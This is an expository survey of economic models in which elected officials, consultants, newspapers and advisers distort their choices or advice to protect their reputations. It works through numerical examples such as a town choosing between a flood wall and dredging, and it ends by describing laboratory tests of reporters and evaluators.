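Take a mayor who is slightly behind a challenger who has a 55% chance of being an expert. If he builds the wall, voters put his own chance at 54% and replace him. If he dredges and it works, they put it at 57% and keep him. Now suppose he is a weaker official and his signal favours the wall, so dredging has only a one in eight chance of being right. If all he wants is to stay in office, he dredges anyway, because that chance is better than certain defeat.

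Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts use the term "fake leadership" for an official's choice of an unpopular policy that his own evidence also counts against. He chooses it because no other policy can show voters he was right. The public may think he has the courage to do what is necessary.

The gamble can't become common in this example. If many weaker mayors took it, the mayors who built the wall would be more likely to be experts, and voters would start to re-elect them. In equilibrium, weaker mayors who care only about office take the gamble about 5% of the time when their signal favours the wall.

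It is rarer still if they also care about the policy itself. With Devdariani and Hirsch's payoffs, a weaker mayor in this example would never take the gamble, because he would be giving up a seven-in-eight chance of being right this term. He would take it only if the question were more evenly balanced and his evidence much weaker. Suppose the popular policy is right 52% of the time and weaker officials are right 55% of the time. Even when his signal favours the popular policy, the unpopular one has a 43% chance of being right, and he may well try it if choosing the popular one would mean certain defeat.

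Pandering and fake leadership both come from the wish to look competent. An official panders when the popular policy would win him the election as long as voters learn nothing more. He fakes leadership when he is losing, needs a visible success, and can get one only from the unpopular policy. He has no reason to do either when the race is lopsided and voters are equally likely to learn how either policy turned out.

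### Voters who choose what to look into

In the 2001 model, information reaches voters by chance. Devdariani and Hirsch instead let voters see the official's choice and then decide whether to make the effort to find out if it was right. In the town, this might mean spending an evening reading the engineers' report.

The model treats the electorate as a single voter, which Devdariani and Hirsch acknowledge is a stronger assumption here than usual. One person among thousands has almost no chance of deciding the election, but still has to spend time investigating. The results are easier to believe for a newspaper or campaign group that investigates on behalf of many voters.

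A voter will look only for something that could change her vote. If she intends to keep the mayor, she looks for a failure, and if she intends to replace him, she looks for a success. When every mayor follows his signal, the wall turns out to be wrong in 6% of the cases where a mayor chooses it, and dredging in 25%. A voter who intends to keep her mayor therefore has much more reason to check up on dredging. The value to her of checking is

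δ(1 − q) × P(the choice was wrong) × g.

The first part, δ(1 − q), is how much better an expert would do than a weaker official next term. The last part is the chance that the challenger is an expert, which matters because a mayor who failed certainly isn't one. If that chance is 40% and δ is 0.9, checking is worth 0.0225 after dredging and about 0.005 after the wall, on a scale where a right decision is worth 1.

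If no one could check, this mayor would be safe with either policy, and even a weaker mayor would follow his signal. If voters check up only on dredging, he can avoid scrutiny by building the wall. Here is the equilibrium for the example at four different costs.

| Cost of checking | Voters check after the wall | Voters check after dredging | Weaker mayors pander on contrary signals |
|---|---|---|---|
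| 0.025 | never | never | 0% |
| 0.015 | never | 42% of the time | 54% |
| 0.010 | 45% of the time | always | 38% |
| 0.003 | always | always | 0% |

Lowering the cost of information makes the mayor less honest at first. When the cost falls from 0.025 to 0.015, weaker mayors go from never pandering to pandering more than half the time. Voters are also worse off at 0.015. They gain nothing from checking, because its benefit exactly equals its cost, and they get about 1.3 fewer right decisions per 100. At 0.003, voters check everything, and the mayor can do no better than follow his signal. Devdariani and Hirsch conclude that subsidising information about government performance can harm voters if it leads them to examine one policy more closely than the other.

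Uneven attention can also help. In a close race without feedback, the mayor would lose the election if he dredged. If voters check up on dredging, he has a chance to be "caught in the act of being good", as Devdariani and Hirsch put it. This makes a weaker official honest if his evidence is good enough. With p at 0.7 and δ at 0.9, he has to be right at least 80% of the time, so checking only on dredging wouldn't work for the mayors in the example, who are right 75% of the time. Voters would have to check after both policies to make them honest.

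However, voters who choose what to check can never cause fake leadership. A mayor who is ahead wants to avoid scrutiny, and voters who intend to keep him look hardest at the unpopular policy because it is more likely to have failed. A mayor who is behind wants scrutiny, but voters who intend to replace him are looking for a success, which the popular policy is more likely to provide. Either way, he has a reason to choose the popular policy. Devdariani points out in the thesis that fake leadership therefore needs another source of unequal information, strong enough to outweigh voters' choices about what to check. Dredging that visibly works or fails within a year would be one such source, since voters would learn the result without reading anything.

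## Maskin and Tirole: officials who want to look like-minded

In Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts's model, all officials want the right policy, but voters don't know which of them can identify it. In a 2004 model by the economists Maskin and Tirole, all officials know which policy is right, but some want a different one, so voters use an official's decisions to infer what that official wants. An official who wants the right policy may then avoid it because choosing it would make voters suspect other aims.

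### The model

The town again has to choose between a flood wall and dredging the river. Residents now give the wall, the popular action, only a 60% chance of being right, so p is 0.6. The mayor knows which project is right. With probability π, here 0.7, he is congruent, meaning he wants what residents would want if they knew what he knows. Otherwise he wants the opposite, perhaps because his friends own land that gains value from whichever project is worse for the town.

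The mayor makes one decision. Residents see it and then either re-elect him or replace him with a challenger, who is also congruent with probability π. The winner makes a second decision, on a new question of the same kind, and does what he likes because there is no third term. Residents get a payoff of 1 for each right decision.

A mayor gets a benefit G in any term in which he chooses the action he prefers. Maskin and Tirole think of this as a wish to leave a legacy, so he gets nothing if a successor makes the same choice. He also gets R for each term in office, which covers the salary, the prestige and the pleasure of being in charge. If he discounts the second term by a factor β, then

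δ = β(G + R) / G

is the value of another term compared with the value of choosing his preferred action now. If R is 1.5 times G and β is 0.8, δ is 2, and he would gladly give up one decision to keep his job. If he cares only about policy, R is zero and δ is 0.8.

### Three ways to decide

Suppose first that nobody finds out before the election whether the mayor was right, so the feedback probability f is zero.

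If residents voted on each question themselves instead of having a mayor, they would choose the popular action both times and expect 2p right decisions, or 1.2. They could also appoint an official for both terms. Maskin and Tirole call any official whose job doesn't depend on his decisions a "judge", so a courtroom judge who has to stand for election counts as a "politician". The appointed official follows his own preference and is right whenever he is congruent, so residents expect 2π right decisions, or 1.4.

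If the mayor faces re-election, δ is above 1, and voters will keep him only if he builds the wall, he builds it. Even a congruent mayor who knows that dredging is right loses G by building the wall but gains the larger amount δG from the extra term. The first decision is right with probability p and the second with probability π, so the expected number of right decisions is p + π, or 1.3. That is halfway between the results for the direct vote and the judge, so a pandering politician can never outperform the better of those two.

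If δ is below 1, every mayor follows his own preference. Out of 100 mayors, 70 are congruent, and they build the wall in the 42 towns where it is right and dredge in the other 28. The 30 non-congruent mayors want the wall only where it is wrong, so they build it in 12 towns and dredge in 18. Of the 54 mayors who build the wall, 78% are congruent, compared with 61% of the 46 who dredge. A challenger has a 70% chance of being congruent, so voters keep the mayors who built the wall and replace those who dredged.

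The first term produces 70 right decisions per 100 towns. In the second, the 42 congruent mayors who kept their jobs are right, and so are 70% of the 46 replacements, which adds 74.2. The total is 1.44 per town. In symbols it is

π + πp + π[π(1 − p) + (1 − π)p] = π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)].

| Who decides | Expected right decisions | With p = 0.6 and π = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Voters directly | 2p | 1.20 |
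| Judge | 2π | 1.40 |
| Politician, δ above 1 | p + π | 1.30 |
| Politician, δ below 1 | π[1 + π + 2p(1 − π)] | 1.44 |

The honest politician beats the judge only because voters can vote him out. The gain is small here, since they throw out 28 congruent mayors to remove 18 non-congruent ones. A direct vote would beat the honest politician if p were above about 0.75.

If p is only a little higher than π and δ is below 1, a mixed system can beat all of these. Voters elect an official for the first term, and if they then reject him, they decide the second question by referendum instead of installing a challenger. With p at 0.72 and π still at 0.7, this yields 1.50 right decisions, compared with 1.49 for the ordinary politician and 1.44 for direct votes. Maskin (2010), in *How Accountable Should Public Officials Be?*, cautions that this advantage may arise only because the model has a last period,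 after which a good official is of no further use.

An official is also less likely to pander on important decisions. If deciding whether to go to war, for example, would give him three times the usual legacy, δ for that decision falls from 2 to 0.67, and he stops pandering. Maskin and Tirole conclude that elected officials should make the most important decisions and judges the most technical ones, although they add that a direct vote may work even better for the important ones.

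### Why would voters reward a choice that tells them nothing?

When every mayor builds the wall, 70% of those who build it are congruent, the same share as in the population, so voters learn nothing about the mayor from his choice. They would do equally well with the challenger, so it is odd that they re-elect the mayor only if he builds the wall. One could as easily imagine an equilibrium in which voters re-elect only mayors who dredge, and so every mayor dredges.

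Maskin and Tirole rule that out by adding a very small number of "ideological" mayors, who care little about office and always follow their preferences. If all the other mayors dredged, only an ideological mayor would build the wall. He would be 78% likely to be congruent, so voters would want to keep him, and the other mayors would start building walls too. When all the others build the wall, an ideological mayor who dredges is only 61% likely to be congruent, and voters are right to replace him.

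There are also equilibria in which some mayors choose at random. In these, a congruent mayor who knows that dredging is right behaves differently from a non-congruent mayor who knows that the wall is right, even though both want to dredge and, without feedback, have the same things to gain and lose. Maskin and Tirole exclude these equilibria by requiring people with identical preferences to act alike. This requirement is reasonable, but the prediction of universal pandering depends on it. With even a slight chance of feedback, the mayors' prospects differ, because feedback would prove only the congruent mayor right to dredge. One of the excluded equilibria then becomes admissible again.

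Voters could stop the pandering if they could commit in advance to a rule for re-election. With δ at 2, they would promise a mayor who builds the wall a 50% chance of re-election, and one who dredges no chance. A 50% chance of a second term is worth exactly G, so a mayor who prefers dredging loses nothing by doing it. The town would get about 1.42 right decisions, slightly more than with a judge. But a mayor who builds the wall under this scheme is 78% likely to be congruent, so voters would then want to re-elect him every time.

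Smart and Sturm (2013), in *Term limits and electoral accountability*, argue that a term limit can serve the same purpose as that promise. In their model, elections continue indefinitely, and even the best equilibrium for voters involves pandering in every term. Suppose a congruent mayor cares only about policy and has a β of 0.8. If he can serve just one more term, that term is worth 0.8G to him, which is less than the G he would give up by pandering. If he can be re-elected indefinitely and expects to pander each time, he will still get the policy he wants in 60% of future terms. Those terms are worth 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.64 + ...), or 2.4G, which is more than G, so he panders now to have influence later.

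A two-term limit makes an unbiased official honest in his first term. It also makes biased officials more open about their bias, which harms voters at first but helps them spot these officials and vote them out. Smart and Sturm find that the two-term limit benefits voters when this harm is small enough, and that a one-term limit is always worse than a two-term limit in their basic model. Their results also hold if voters sometimes learn the truth, provided the chance of this is low.

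A term limit also changes how voters should compare the candidates. A mayor re-elected to his last term no longer has to please voters, while a newly elected challenger does. Voters therefore have an extra reason to keep the mayor if the wish for re-election makes decisions worse, and a reason to prefer the challenger if it makes officials work harder or steal less. Kartik and Van Weelden (2018), in *Reputation Effects and Incumbency (Dis)Advantage*, suggest that this may be one of several reasons why incumbents tend to have an advantage in the United States but often a disadvantage in countries such as India and Brazil.

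### Finding out the truth, or finding out what voters think

So far the mayor has known the right answer from the start. Suppose instead that he knows no more than the residents unless he pays a cost c for an engineering study.

A congruent judge who skips the study builds the wall and is right 60% of the time. The study helps him only in the other 40% of cases, when it shows that he should dredge. It is therefore worth (1 − p)G, or 0.4G, and he orders it if it costs less than that.

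A congruent mayor who faces re-election gets less out of the same study. In the cases where it tells him to dredge, acting on it gains him G but loses him the next term, worth δG. The study is worth only

(1 − p)(1 − δ)G,

where δ now allows for the cost of information next term as well. If δ is 0.5, that comes to 0.2G. If the study costs 0.3G, the judge will order it and the politician will build the wall without asking, although he would have followed the engineers' advice had it been free. A δ below 1 is therefore no longer enough to prevent pandering. If δ is 1 or more, the study is worth nothing to him.

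However, he has a good reason to commission an opinion poll. Suppose he knows which project he prefers but has no idea which one residents favour, and δ is 2. If he follows his preference, he gets G for certain and an even chance of a second term, for an expected total of 2G. If he takes a poll, half the time he learns that residents agree with him and gets 3G. The other half of the time he learns that they disagree, so he panders and gets 2G. The poll is therefore worth 0.5G to him on average, but it would be worth nothing to a judge. In Prendergast's model, the analyst had the same kind of reason to study her manager instead of the launch.

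Maskin and Tirole consider money spent on polls wasted, but they admit that their model probably exaggerates the case against elected officials here, because it assumes that knowing what the public believes doesn't help officials find the right answer. But residents who have lived by the river for forty years, for example, may know where it floods.

### How feedback changes the result

Now suppose that a storm comes before the election with probability f and shows whether the mayor was right. Voters then keep him only if he was. If there is no storm, they can judge him only by his choice.

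If a congruent mayor knows that dredging is right but builds the wall anyway, he keeps his job unless a storm exposes him, which is worth δ(1 − f) in units of G. If he dredges, he gets 1 now but wins a second term only if a storm proves him right, for a total of 1 + δf. Universal pandering can therefore survive only if δ(1 − 2f) is greater than 1. When δ is 2, f must be below 0.25.

Feedback also puts pressure on non-congruent mayors. A non-congruent mayor who does what is right for the town gives up 1 now but avoids being caught. When δf is above 1, this threat makes every mayor choose the right action in the first term, whatever he wants himself. Maskin and Tirole call this "forward-looking pandering", because the mayor is trying to please voters who will be better informed by election day. With δ at 2, it happens when f is above 0.5. The town then gets 1 + π, or 1.7, right decisions. Voters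 still can't tell which mayors are congruent, because all of them chose the right action in the first term, so 30% of those who stay on will do the wrong thing in their second.

At lower values of f, there is an equilibrium in which congruent mayors always do the right thing and non-congruent mayors sometimes do. A non-congruent mayor who knows that the wall is right prefers to dredge but builds the wall with probability 2 − 1/p, or one time in three. Out of 100 mayors, 18 are in this position, and 6 of them build the wall. First-term decisions are then right in 76 towns, compared with 70 under judges. The rate stops at one in three because 60 mayors now build the wall and 42 of them, or 70%, are congruent, so voters who have seen no storm are willing either to keep a builder or to replace him. They keep him just often enough to make the non-congruent mayor indifferent between building and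 dredging, which is 29% of the time if f is 0.3.

Pandering of this kind benefits voters, because it makes a self-interested official act as though he shared their aims. His evidence and their opinion both favour the wall, so he is suppressing his own wishes rather than his evidence.

| Chance of feedback, f (with δ = 2) | What mayors do in the first term | Right decisions over two terms |
|---|---|---|
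| 0 | All choose the popular action | 1.30 |
| Above 0, below 0.25 | Either all choose the popular action, or only some non-congruent mayors pander | 1.30, or 1.46 to 1.50 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Some non-congruent mayors pander | 1.50 to 1.54 |
| Above 0.5 | All choose the right action | 1.70 |

A judge would score 1.40 in every row, because feedback can't affect someone whom voters can't remove. In this example, elections beat lifetime appointment once the chance of feedback reaches one in four, and may do so at lower chances. Below one in four, the model allows two very different outcomes and doesn't determine which will occur.

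Feedback may also improve the candidates, because it makes office more attractive to people who want what voters want and less attractive to people who hope to get away with something else. Maskin and Tirole see this as an argument for independent bodies that assess the government's performance, such as the US General Accounting Office, as it was then called. They tentatively suggest that such a body should not answer to voters, because an elected watchdog might also pander.

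Better feedback is sometimes more useful than more attention from voters. In *When the light shines too much*, Trombetta (2020) lets voters choose how much attention to pay. He finds that they may watch the politician's actions too closely and put too little effort into learning what the situation required, which leads to more pandering. In the flood example, residents who didn't know which project the mayor had chosen would have no way to reward him for choosing the wall.

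### Majorities and minorities

So far, one policy has been right for all the residents. Maskin and Tirole also consider a town in which the majority knows that it wants one action and the minority knows that it wants the other. Only the official knows whether the majority's choice would harm the minority so much that the town as a whole would lose.

A direct vote always goes to the majority. A judge sides with the group he favours or, if he is fair-minded, weighs both groups' interests. An elected official with δ below 1 does the same in his first term, but the majority then removes officials who sided with the minority, including some who were being fair. Judges are therefore best when serious harm to the minority is likely, direct votes when it is unlikely, and elected officials in between. If δ is above 1, elected officials pander to the majority and are never the best choice. Maskin and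 Tirole use this result to interpret the US Constitution. Questions about constitutional rights are more likely to involve serious harm to a minority, and they go to judges with lifetime appointments.

In their later paper *Pandering and pork-barrel politics*, Maskin and Tirole (2019) describe an electorate with many minorities and no fixed majority. An official spends public money on particular groups to persuade each of them that he cares about it. He usually spends too much, but voters who can see the total may take it as a bad sign, which would make him more careful.

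### The assumptions that carry most weight

Building the wall helps a mayor's reputation because the wall is probably right and non-congruent mayors want the opposite of what is right. Maskin and Tirole say that their results would still hold if non-congruent officials merely disagreed with voters more often than congruent ones. But voters may have a more definite idea of what a bad official wants. In *The Unelected Hand?*, Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari (2024) assume that bad officials always favour the same policy, such as a tax cut for the rich. A good official who wants to be re-elected may then refuse to cut taxes even when he knows that a cut would be right, and even if voters initially thought it was probably a good idea. He is distancing himself from bad officials rather than echoing public opinion. Some political scientists call this posturing.

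Lodato and colleagues then give unelected bureaucrats some chance of overruling the politician. If that chance is high enough, good politicians stop trying to look good at the expense of policy. But bureaucrats may serve special interests themselves, and voters can't remove them, so an intermediate amount of influence can be best. Even honest bureaucrats may let a pandering politician's bad policy pass if it does only limited harm, to help a good politician win the election.

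The most encouraging result, in which frequent feedback makes every official choose the right action, depends on the model having only two terms. Maskin and Tirole note that if new officials kept arriving and each could serve two terms, some non-congruent officials would still do as they liked, however good the feedback was. The legacy motive also matters, because a mayor who would be happy to see his successor do the right thing has less to lose by leaving office. His δ is therefore lower, and he is less likely to pander.

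The model also has a single official choosing between two actions. *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (Kartik, Squintani and Tinn, 2024) studies two candidates who care only about winning and can propose anything along a scale. Suppose they must propose a height for the wall. Residents expect 3 metres to be best. One candidate's engineers say 5 metres and the other's say 4, and both estimates are as reliable as the residents' guess. Honest candidates would each average their engineers' figure with that guess and propose 4 metres and 3.5. Residents who understand this can work out both engineers' figures and average all three numbers. The result is 4 metres, so they elect the candidate who proposed it, even though he moved further from their original opinion.

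Each candidate therefore has a reason to exaggerate what his engineers told him. Kartik and colleagues call this exaggeration "anti-pandering". They find an equilibrium in which both candidates do it, and show that voters would be better off if the candidates leaned somewhat towards public opinion instead. If the only choices were a wall of fixed height and dredging, neither candidate could exaggerate in this way.

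## Advisers who want to be thought well informed

Unlike a mayor, who decides what to build, a consultant only gives an opinion. Economists call this cheap talk because the opinion has no direct effect on either side and matters only through what the listener infers from it. In reputational cheap talk, the adviser's reward depends on how well informed the listener later thinks she is. This roughly describes the position that consultants, analysts and forecasters are often in, since a good reputation brings in clients.

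*Professional advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows that an adviser who wants to be thought well informed generally has some reason not to be honest, even if the truth always comes out and the listener can soon check what she said.

### An adviser who is right 60% of the time

The following example is simpler than their model. A builder thinks there is a 70% chance that steel will cost more in a year, and he asks a consultant. Half of all consultants are good, and their evidence points the right way 70% of the time. The other half are poor, and their evidence points the right way only 50% of the time. This consultant doesn't know which kind she is, so she expects her evidence to be right 60% of the time. In a year the builder will see the price of steel and work out the probability that she is good, and she cares only about that probability.

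Suppose the builder expects her to report her evidence honestly. He will then put the chance that she is good at 58% if she turns out to be right and 38% if she turns out to be wrong.

Her evidence points to no rise. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is right is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.39.

If she reports no rise, her expected reputation is 0.39 × 58% + 0.61 × 38%, or about 46%. If she reports a rise, the two weights swap and it is about 50%. She therefore reports a rise whichever way her evidence points.

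A builder who understands this will ignore her. He learns nothing about steel or about her ability, and her reputation stays at 50%. She still has no reason to report no rise, because if he took that report for honest contrary evidence, her expected reputation would fall to 46%. She can't be partly honest either. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2002), in *Professional Advice*, an earlier version of the paper, note that when an adviser can have only two possible signals, if she can reveal any of her information, she can reveal all of it.

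The consultant does think a rise is more likely, so she isn't lying about her best guess. But the builder remains 70% confident of a rise when her evidence should have lowered his confidence to 61%, and this can cost him money. Suppose stocking up on steel now saves him $1,000 if the price rises and loses him $2,000 if it doesn't, so he should do it only if he is more than 67% confident. Over 100 such decisions, he stocks up every time and makes $10,000. With honest reports, he would stock up 54 times, be right 42 times, and make $18,000.

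He could ask her for a probability instead of a yes or no, but she would then say 78%, the figure that favourable evidence would have justified. A payment formula fixed in advance would work better. If he reduced her pay in proportion to the squared gap between her stated probability and the outcome (1 for a rise, 0 for no rise), her best answer would be an honest 61%. Her reputation doesn't follow a formula fixed in advance, because the builder will draw whatever conclusions about her ability the report supports.

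Feedback stopped the pandering in Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts's model, where even the weaker mayors were right 75% of the time, which was enough to overturn a prior of 70%. Here feedback fails even when it is certain to come, because the adviser's evidence is too weak to overturn the prior. An adviser who knows that the truth will come out has a good reason to name the answer she thinks is more likely, but that answer reveals her evidence only if the evidence could have changed it.

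### Direction without strength

Real evidence can be strong or weak, and Ottaviani and Sørensen allow for this. In the two-outcome version of their model, the true state x is either −1 or 1. The adviser's signal s can be any number from −1 to 1. Its sign gives the direction of her evidence and its size gives the strength. Her ability t lies between 0 and 1, and the probability density of her signal is

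f(s | x, t) = (1 + stx) / 2.

If t is 0, the signal is pure noise. The higher t is, the more often the signal has the same sign as the truth.

Suppose the listener starts at 50-50 on whether x is 1 and expects the adviser's ability to be 0.5. If the adviser's signal is 0.8, she should be 70% confident that x is 1. If the listener took every claim at face value, the adviser would do best to claim a signal of about 0.42, because a bold claim would hurt her reputation more if it proved wrong than it would help if it proved right. But a listener who expects such caution can't take claims at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that in this model at most two different messages survive in equilibrium, so the adviser can say which way her evidence points but not how strongly.

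Even that much is possible only if the listener is close to undecided. If the adviser's expected ability is 0.5, the prior has to be between about 49.3% and 50.7%. A better reputation widens the range, but even an adviser with the best reputation isn't credible if the prior is above two-thirds or below one-third. So at a prior of 70%, the builder would learn nothing from this kind of adviser either.

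These exact limits depend on the form of the signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen construct another kind of signal that allows three messages, and the 2002 version includes a symmetric case in which an adviser tells the whole truth because the listener considers every state equally likely. The loss of detail is more general, and it persists even if the adviser cares about the quality of the listener's decision, as long as she cares enough about her reputation.

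Asking more advisers may not help. Suppose the builder starts at 50-50 and consults people like the first consultant one after another, each of whom hears the earlier reports. The first two lose nothing by reporting honestly. If both report a rise, the probability of a rise goes up to 69%. A third consultant with contrary evidence would still put it at 60%, so she reports a rise too, and so does everyone after her. If the first two disagree, the probability returns to 50% and the process starts again with the next pair. Eventually a pair will agree, and there is a 31% chance that they are wrong. The majority of 100 honest reports would be right about 98% of the time. Ottaviani and Sørensen find the same pattern in their model, where advisers stop revealing anything new while the question is still open.

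### Newspapers and their readers

On 2 December 2003, the New York Times and Al Jazeera reported on a battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. The Times began with American commanders' vow that the killing of as many as 54 insurgents would serve as a lesson. Al Jazeera began with the commanders' admission that they had no proof of that number, and added that the only bodies at the hospital were those of civilians. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) uses these reports to show how outlets can slant the same facts, and offers an explanation that assumes readers want only the truth and owners want only profit.

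Readers can rarely check a newspaper's reporting, so they judge its quality partly by how likely its stories seem. If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will sensibly conclude that the paper has poor sources or poor judgement. A newspaper that depends on its reputation will therefore hesitate to print such a story, even if its own evidence supports it.

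The outlets in the model differ much as the expert and weaker mayors do, so the numbers from the flood example also apply here if profits rise in proportion to reputation. Outlets with imperfect evidence all report honestly only if readers have at least a 61% chance of learning the truth before they decide whether to keep subscribing.

Quick feedback weakens the slant because a newspaper that contradicts its own evidence to agree with its readers will probably turn out to be wrong. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little slant in weather forecasts and sports predictions, and more in reports on foreign wars, tax policy or climate science.

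Rivals can also expose a false report. Suppose each independent rival has a 30% chance of exposing it. Two rivals raise the chance to 51%, which is too low, but three raise it to 66%. If one company owns all the outlets, adding more may make no difference.

Gentzkow and Shapiro present some evidence for both predictions. Local sports columnists don't excessively favour their home teams when they forecast results. Before the 2000 US presidential election, television news treated Bush and Gore more evenly in more competitive markets. The second finding helps distinguish their theory from that of Mullainathan and Shleifer, who assume that readers enjoy having their views confirmed and predict that competition will increase slant. But competitive markets may also differ in other ways, such as how evenly their viewers are divided, so the comparison is only suggestive.

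### An adviser who fears seeming biased

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) presents a model in which an honest adviser may withhold good news about a risky asset. In one illustration, an investor thinks the asset is equally likely to do well or badly, and his adviser's evidence is right 80% of the time. Half of all advisers want what is best for the investor, and the other half always say "buy" because they want to get rid of surplus stock.

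Biased advisers always say "buy", so if honest advisers report what they find, the investor can be sure that anyone who says "don't buy" is honest. When an adviser says "buy", the chance that she is honest falls from 50% to 44% if the asset does well, and to 17% if it does badly. Even a correct "buy" therefore leaves her with a worse reputation than a mistaken "don't buy".

The adviser in Morris's model cares about her reputation only because she wants the investor to listen next time. If he trusts her completely, a future "buy" recommendation will raise his confidence in an asset from 50% to 80%. If he thinks there is a 44% chance that she is honest, it will raise his confidence only to 59%. She may therefore give him bad advice today so that he will listen when she has good advice to give.

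In Morris's model, the investor chooses an amount to invest. The ideal amount is 1 if the asset does well and 0 if it does badly, and the loss to both the investor and an honest adviser is the squared gap between the chosen amount and the ideal. If the biased advisers care mostly about today's sale, then with the numbers above, an honest adviser with good news would say "don't buy" only when the next decision mattered about 12 times as much as the current one. That condition is hard to meet when the two investments are similar, but not when a small first question starts a long relationship.

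If advisers care enough about the future, their advice stops depending on the evidence and becomes worthless. As honest advisers say "buy" less often, saying it looks more suspicious, which gives biased advisers a stronger reason to avoid it too. Morris's title comes from the example of a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. She fears that saying so will make her look racist, so she recommends the policy. Listeners who expect this will also disbelieve a colleague who sincerely supports it.

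This adviser is avoiding whatever a biased adviser would say, as the good official in Lodato, Mavridis and Vaccari's model does when he refuses to cut taxes. She isn't echoing the investor's opinion, because he had none about the asset. Whether avoiding the biased answer brings an adviser closer to the listener's opinion depends on what the listener thinks biased people want.

The investor might do better if he could promise not to hold today's advice against his adviser. But judging advisers by what they say leads biased ones to moderate their advice to protect their reputations, and it lets him learn over time whom to trust. He would lose both benefits if he made that promise. Morris finds that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm from honest advisers' silence.

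### Persuasion with no reputation at stake

Advisers can also distort their advice when nobody doubts their ability or aims and they have no future business to protect. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) study an adviser who wants the listener to choose the best of several new projects but gains nothing if the listener turns them all down.

Their example has two projects, which can be thought of as software systems that a consultant could install for a firm. System A is worth either 1 or 7 to the firm, and system B either 4 or 6, with equal chances. Only the consultant knows the actual values, and he gets the same benefit as the firm from whichever system it installs. The firm can also keep its old software, which is worth 5.2 to the firm but nothing to him.

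If he always recommended the better system, a recommendation of A would mean it was worth 7. A recommendation of B would mean it was worth 4 or 6, which averages 5, and the firm would keep its old software. A is therefore "conditionally better-looking", in Che and colleagues' phrase, although its average value before any recommendation is 4 and B's is 5.

In the informative equilibrium, the firm always accepts a recommendation of A but accepts a recommendation of B only a quarter of the time. When A is worth 1 and B is worth 4, the consultant can get 1 for certain by recommending A, or a one-in-four chance of 4 by recommending B. These are equally good for him, and in this case he recommends A one time in three. Because he sometimes recommends A when B is worth only 4, the average value of B when he does recommend it rises to 5.2, just enough to make the firm willing to accept it.

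A better alternative can therefore harm the listener. If the old software were worth 5, the consultant would be honest and the firm could expect 6 on average. With the old software worth 5.2, the firm can expect only 5.75. It would do better to let the consultant choose, because he would always pick the better system and the firm could again expect 6. Che and colleagues show more generally that delegation is better than advice whenever the advice involves pandering. Committing to a decision rule in advance reduces pandering but doesn't usually eliminate it.

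Che and colleagues use "pandering" to mean leaning towards the option that looks best once the adviser has recommended it. That may not be the option the listener would have chosen without advice (here, the old software). Better feedback on past advice would do little to help a manager stop this kind of pandering, because the consultant isn't trying to prove anything about himself.

### When advisers lean the other way

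*Information control in reputational cheap talk* (Anbarci, Ghosh and Roy, 2017) builds on a 2004 model by Gilat Levy in which experts, unlike the steel consultant, know how good they are. An expert who doubts her evidence will then stick with the popular answer, so an unpopular answer suggests confidence.

Suppose consultants' accuracy is spread evenly from 50% to 100%, each knows her own, and the prior is still 70%. In equilibrium, the builder's estimates of a consultant's accuracy are as follows.

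| Her report | If she is right | If she is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Popular answer | 77% | 65% |
| Unpopular answer | 79% | 69% |

A consultant with 60% accuracy and contrary evidence still thinks the unpopular answer has only a 39% chance of being right. But she can now expect the builder to estimate her accuracy at about 73% if she gives the unpopular answer and 72% if she gives the popular one. So she reports the unpopular answer against her best guess, as does every consultant with contrary evidence and an accuracy between about 54% and 70%. Her motive resembles the motive for fake leadership, although here the builder learns the truth whichever answer she gives.

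A choice between rival advisers can also remove the pull towards the prior. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026), a judge has to choose between an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing. Both speakers want to be chosen, and both know which of them is the expert.

Suppose the builder is the judge, and the price of steel will change by anything from −$100 to +$100 a tonne, with every figure equally likely. His own rough estimate is always within $50 of the true change. If one speaker's figure is more than $50 from his estimate, he knows that speaker is the quack. If both figures are within $50 of his estimate, and the quack is equally likely to name any figure in the range, he can't tell which speaker to believe.

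If the builder then tossed a coin, the quack would do best to predict no change, which has a 50% chance of seeming plausible, compared with 25% for a prediction of +$100. But the builder can favour the more extreme claim when both are plausible, and he loses nothing by doing so because the two speakers are equally credible. If he favours it to the right degree, he picks the quack 83% of the time when the quack plausibly predicts +$100, and 42% of the time when the quack plausibly predicts no change. Either way, the quack's overall chance of being picked is 21%, so he has no reason to prefer moderate claims. The expert tells the truth, and the builder picks him 79% of the time. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other way of organising the debate would do better.

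Ottaviani and Sørensen's adviser gets no such help. Her reward is the listener's belief about her, so two equally credible advisers must get the same reward. Hörner and Onuchic's judge can treat two such advisers differently, but he has no incentive to favour extreme claims by exactly the amount needed to prevent pandering. If he chose between the two by tossing a coin, the pandering would return.

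Some pandering also returns if the judge already favours one speaker. If the builder thinks the first speaker is 60% likely to be the expert, but that speaker is the quack, he will keep his predictions between −$67 and +$67. If the quack is the less trusted speaker, he still uses the whole range. Moderate claims also become more common if moderate truths are more common. With a single speaker whom the judge can accept or reject, the quack may instead make too many extreme claims, because a plausible extreme claim is stronger evidence of expertise.

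The expert can be honest without perfect knowledge, but only if the quack knows nothing beyond a blurred version of what the expert knows. If each had separate evidence, Hörner and Onuchic's proof wouldn't apply. Their main application concerns a rater who compares two chatbots' answers, only one of which draws on a reliable source. For the result to hold, raters who find both answers plausible would have to lean towards the one they had thought less likely beforehand.

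## Laboratory and field tests with people

Researchers rarely see a president's briefings or an analyst's private doubts. In a laboratory, they supply the evidence themselves, so they can count how often people suppress it.

### Advisers with coloured balls

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory of advisers who want to seem well informed. In each round, a "reporter" got a ball with a visible coloured shell and a hidden coloured core. The ball came from one of two equally likely urns, and nobody knew which. In the informative urn, every ball's shell and core were the same colour, while in the other urn, the shell's colour gave no information about the core's.

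The reporter told an "evaluator" the colour of the shell. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter earned one euro cent for each percentage point of that estimate, and so could earn more by appearing to have good evidence.

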